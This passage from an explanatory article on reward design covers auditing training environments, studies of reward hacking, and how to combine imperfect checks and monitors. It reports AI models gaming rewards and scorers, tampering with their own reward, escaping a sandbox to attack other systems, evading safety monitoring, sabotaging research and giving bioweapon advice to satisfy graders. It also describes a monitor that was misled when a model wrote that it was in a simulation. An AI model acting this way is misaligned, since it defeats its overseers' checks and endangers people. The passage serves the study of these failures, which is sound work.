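This is more than 2 whenever x is below two-thirds, so an optimal boat would take a 60 percent chance of crashing to save 20 steps. With a crash penalty of 12, it would still take up to a 22 percent chance. None of the four behaviours in the earlier tables reveals this problem, but a designer can find it in a few minutes without training anything.

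Developers of language models have to audit many rewards. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems that included reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings, and reinstated them only after repairs. Employees had been producing new environments faster than the company could check them. Some human reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. In the formula above, such a reviewer lowers d, the chance of recognising a fault, even when the automatic check has already found it.

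### What a model learns from flawed environments

A model trained in a flawed environment may learn more than a trick for one task. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments. Monitoring had caught a model exploiting the reward in some of them during an earlier training run, and reviewers had found that a model could exploit it in the others.

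The resulting model pursued high scores even when this meant taking potentially harmful actions. In simulated security exercises, it broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own reward, tried to evade safety monitoring to cheat on a task, and gave advice on building biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models behaved better in the security exercises.

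According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that discusses the study, the model did no worse than the ordinary one on safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it still refused to help a user plan a terrorist attack. But it would do such things if it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and the grader was clearly visible.

An earlier Anthropic experiment had found broader effects. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to exploit its rewards and then trained it on real programming environments. *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, by thezvi, quotes their report that the model began to sabotage research and cooperate with bad actors as soon as it learned to cheat. When they described the cheating as acceptable during training, the model still learned to cheat but didn't develop these other behaviors. The experiments differed in their starting models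 and in how they introduced the cheating, so it isn't clear which difference explains the broader effects.

Qi and colleagues chose only environments that a model could exploit. Such environments make up a small part of an ordinary training mix, so the experiment shows what concentrated exposure can do, but not how much harm a few flawed environments cause. Outside such experiments, models have also tried to exploit scores. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated a real attack by OpenAI's agents and found that the agents had worked for days on ways to trick an evaluation's scorer (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

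### Combining imperfect checks

Checks with these gaps are still useful. If three checks each catch 60 percent of faults and their errors are independent, only 6.4 percent of faults (0.4³) get past all three. A fourth check of the same quality would reduce this to 2.6 percent.

The calculation changes if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose none of them can detect a fifth of the faults, and each catches 75 percent of the rest. Each check alone still catches 60 percent. But all three together now miss

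0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.21

or 21 percent, and further checks of the same kind can never bring this below 20 percent. Three people reading the same shortened passage share a blind spot of this sort. A designer would gain more by giving one of them the full text, or by replacing one with a test that moves the coin.

Anthropic's assessment of its security incidents gives a small example of how monitors differ in what they miss. The company tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three main incidents. One set, which examined the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. The classifiers that accompany one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents, and those that guard its programming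 tool would have blocked two. Anthropic ran these tests after it knew what had happened, so they are weaker evidence of how well the same monitors would catch a new kind of incident.

Training can also make independent checks fail together. If three checks all contribute to the reward, the agent gains most from faults that escape all three, so their combined miss rate rises even if it was low when training began. Designers can reduce the pressure to evade some checks by keeping them out of the reward and using them only to decide whether to stop training or repair an environment. Some pressure remains if the designer keeps changing the reward until those checks pass. Blocking an action during training can create the same pressure, since a blocked attempt usually receives less reward. To avoid giving the model an incentive to evade its classifier, Anthropic modified the version it used in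 evaluations when it added the classifier to its higher-risk training environments.
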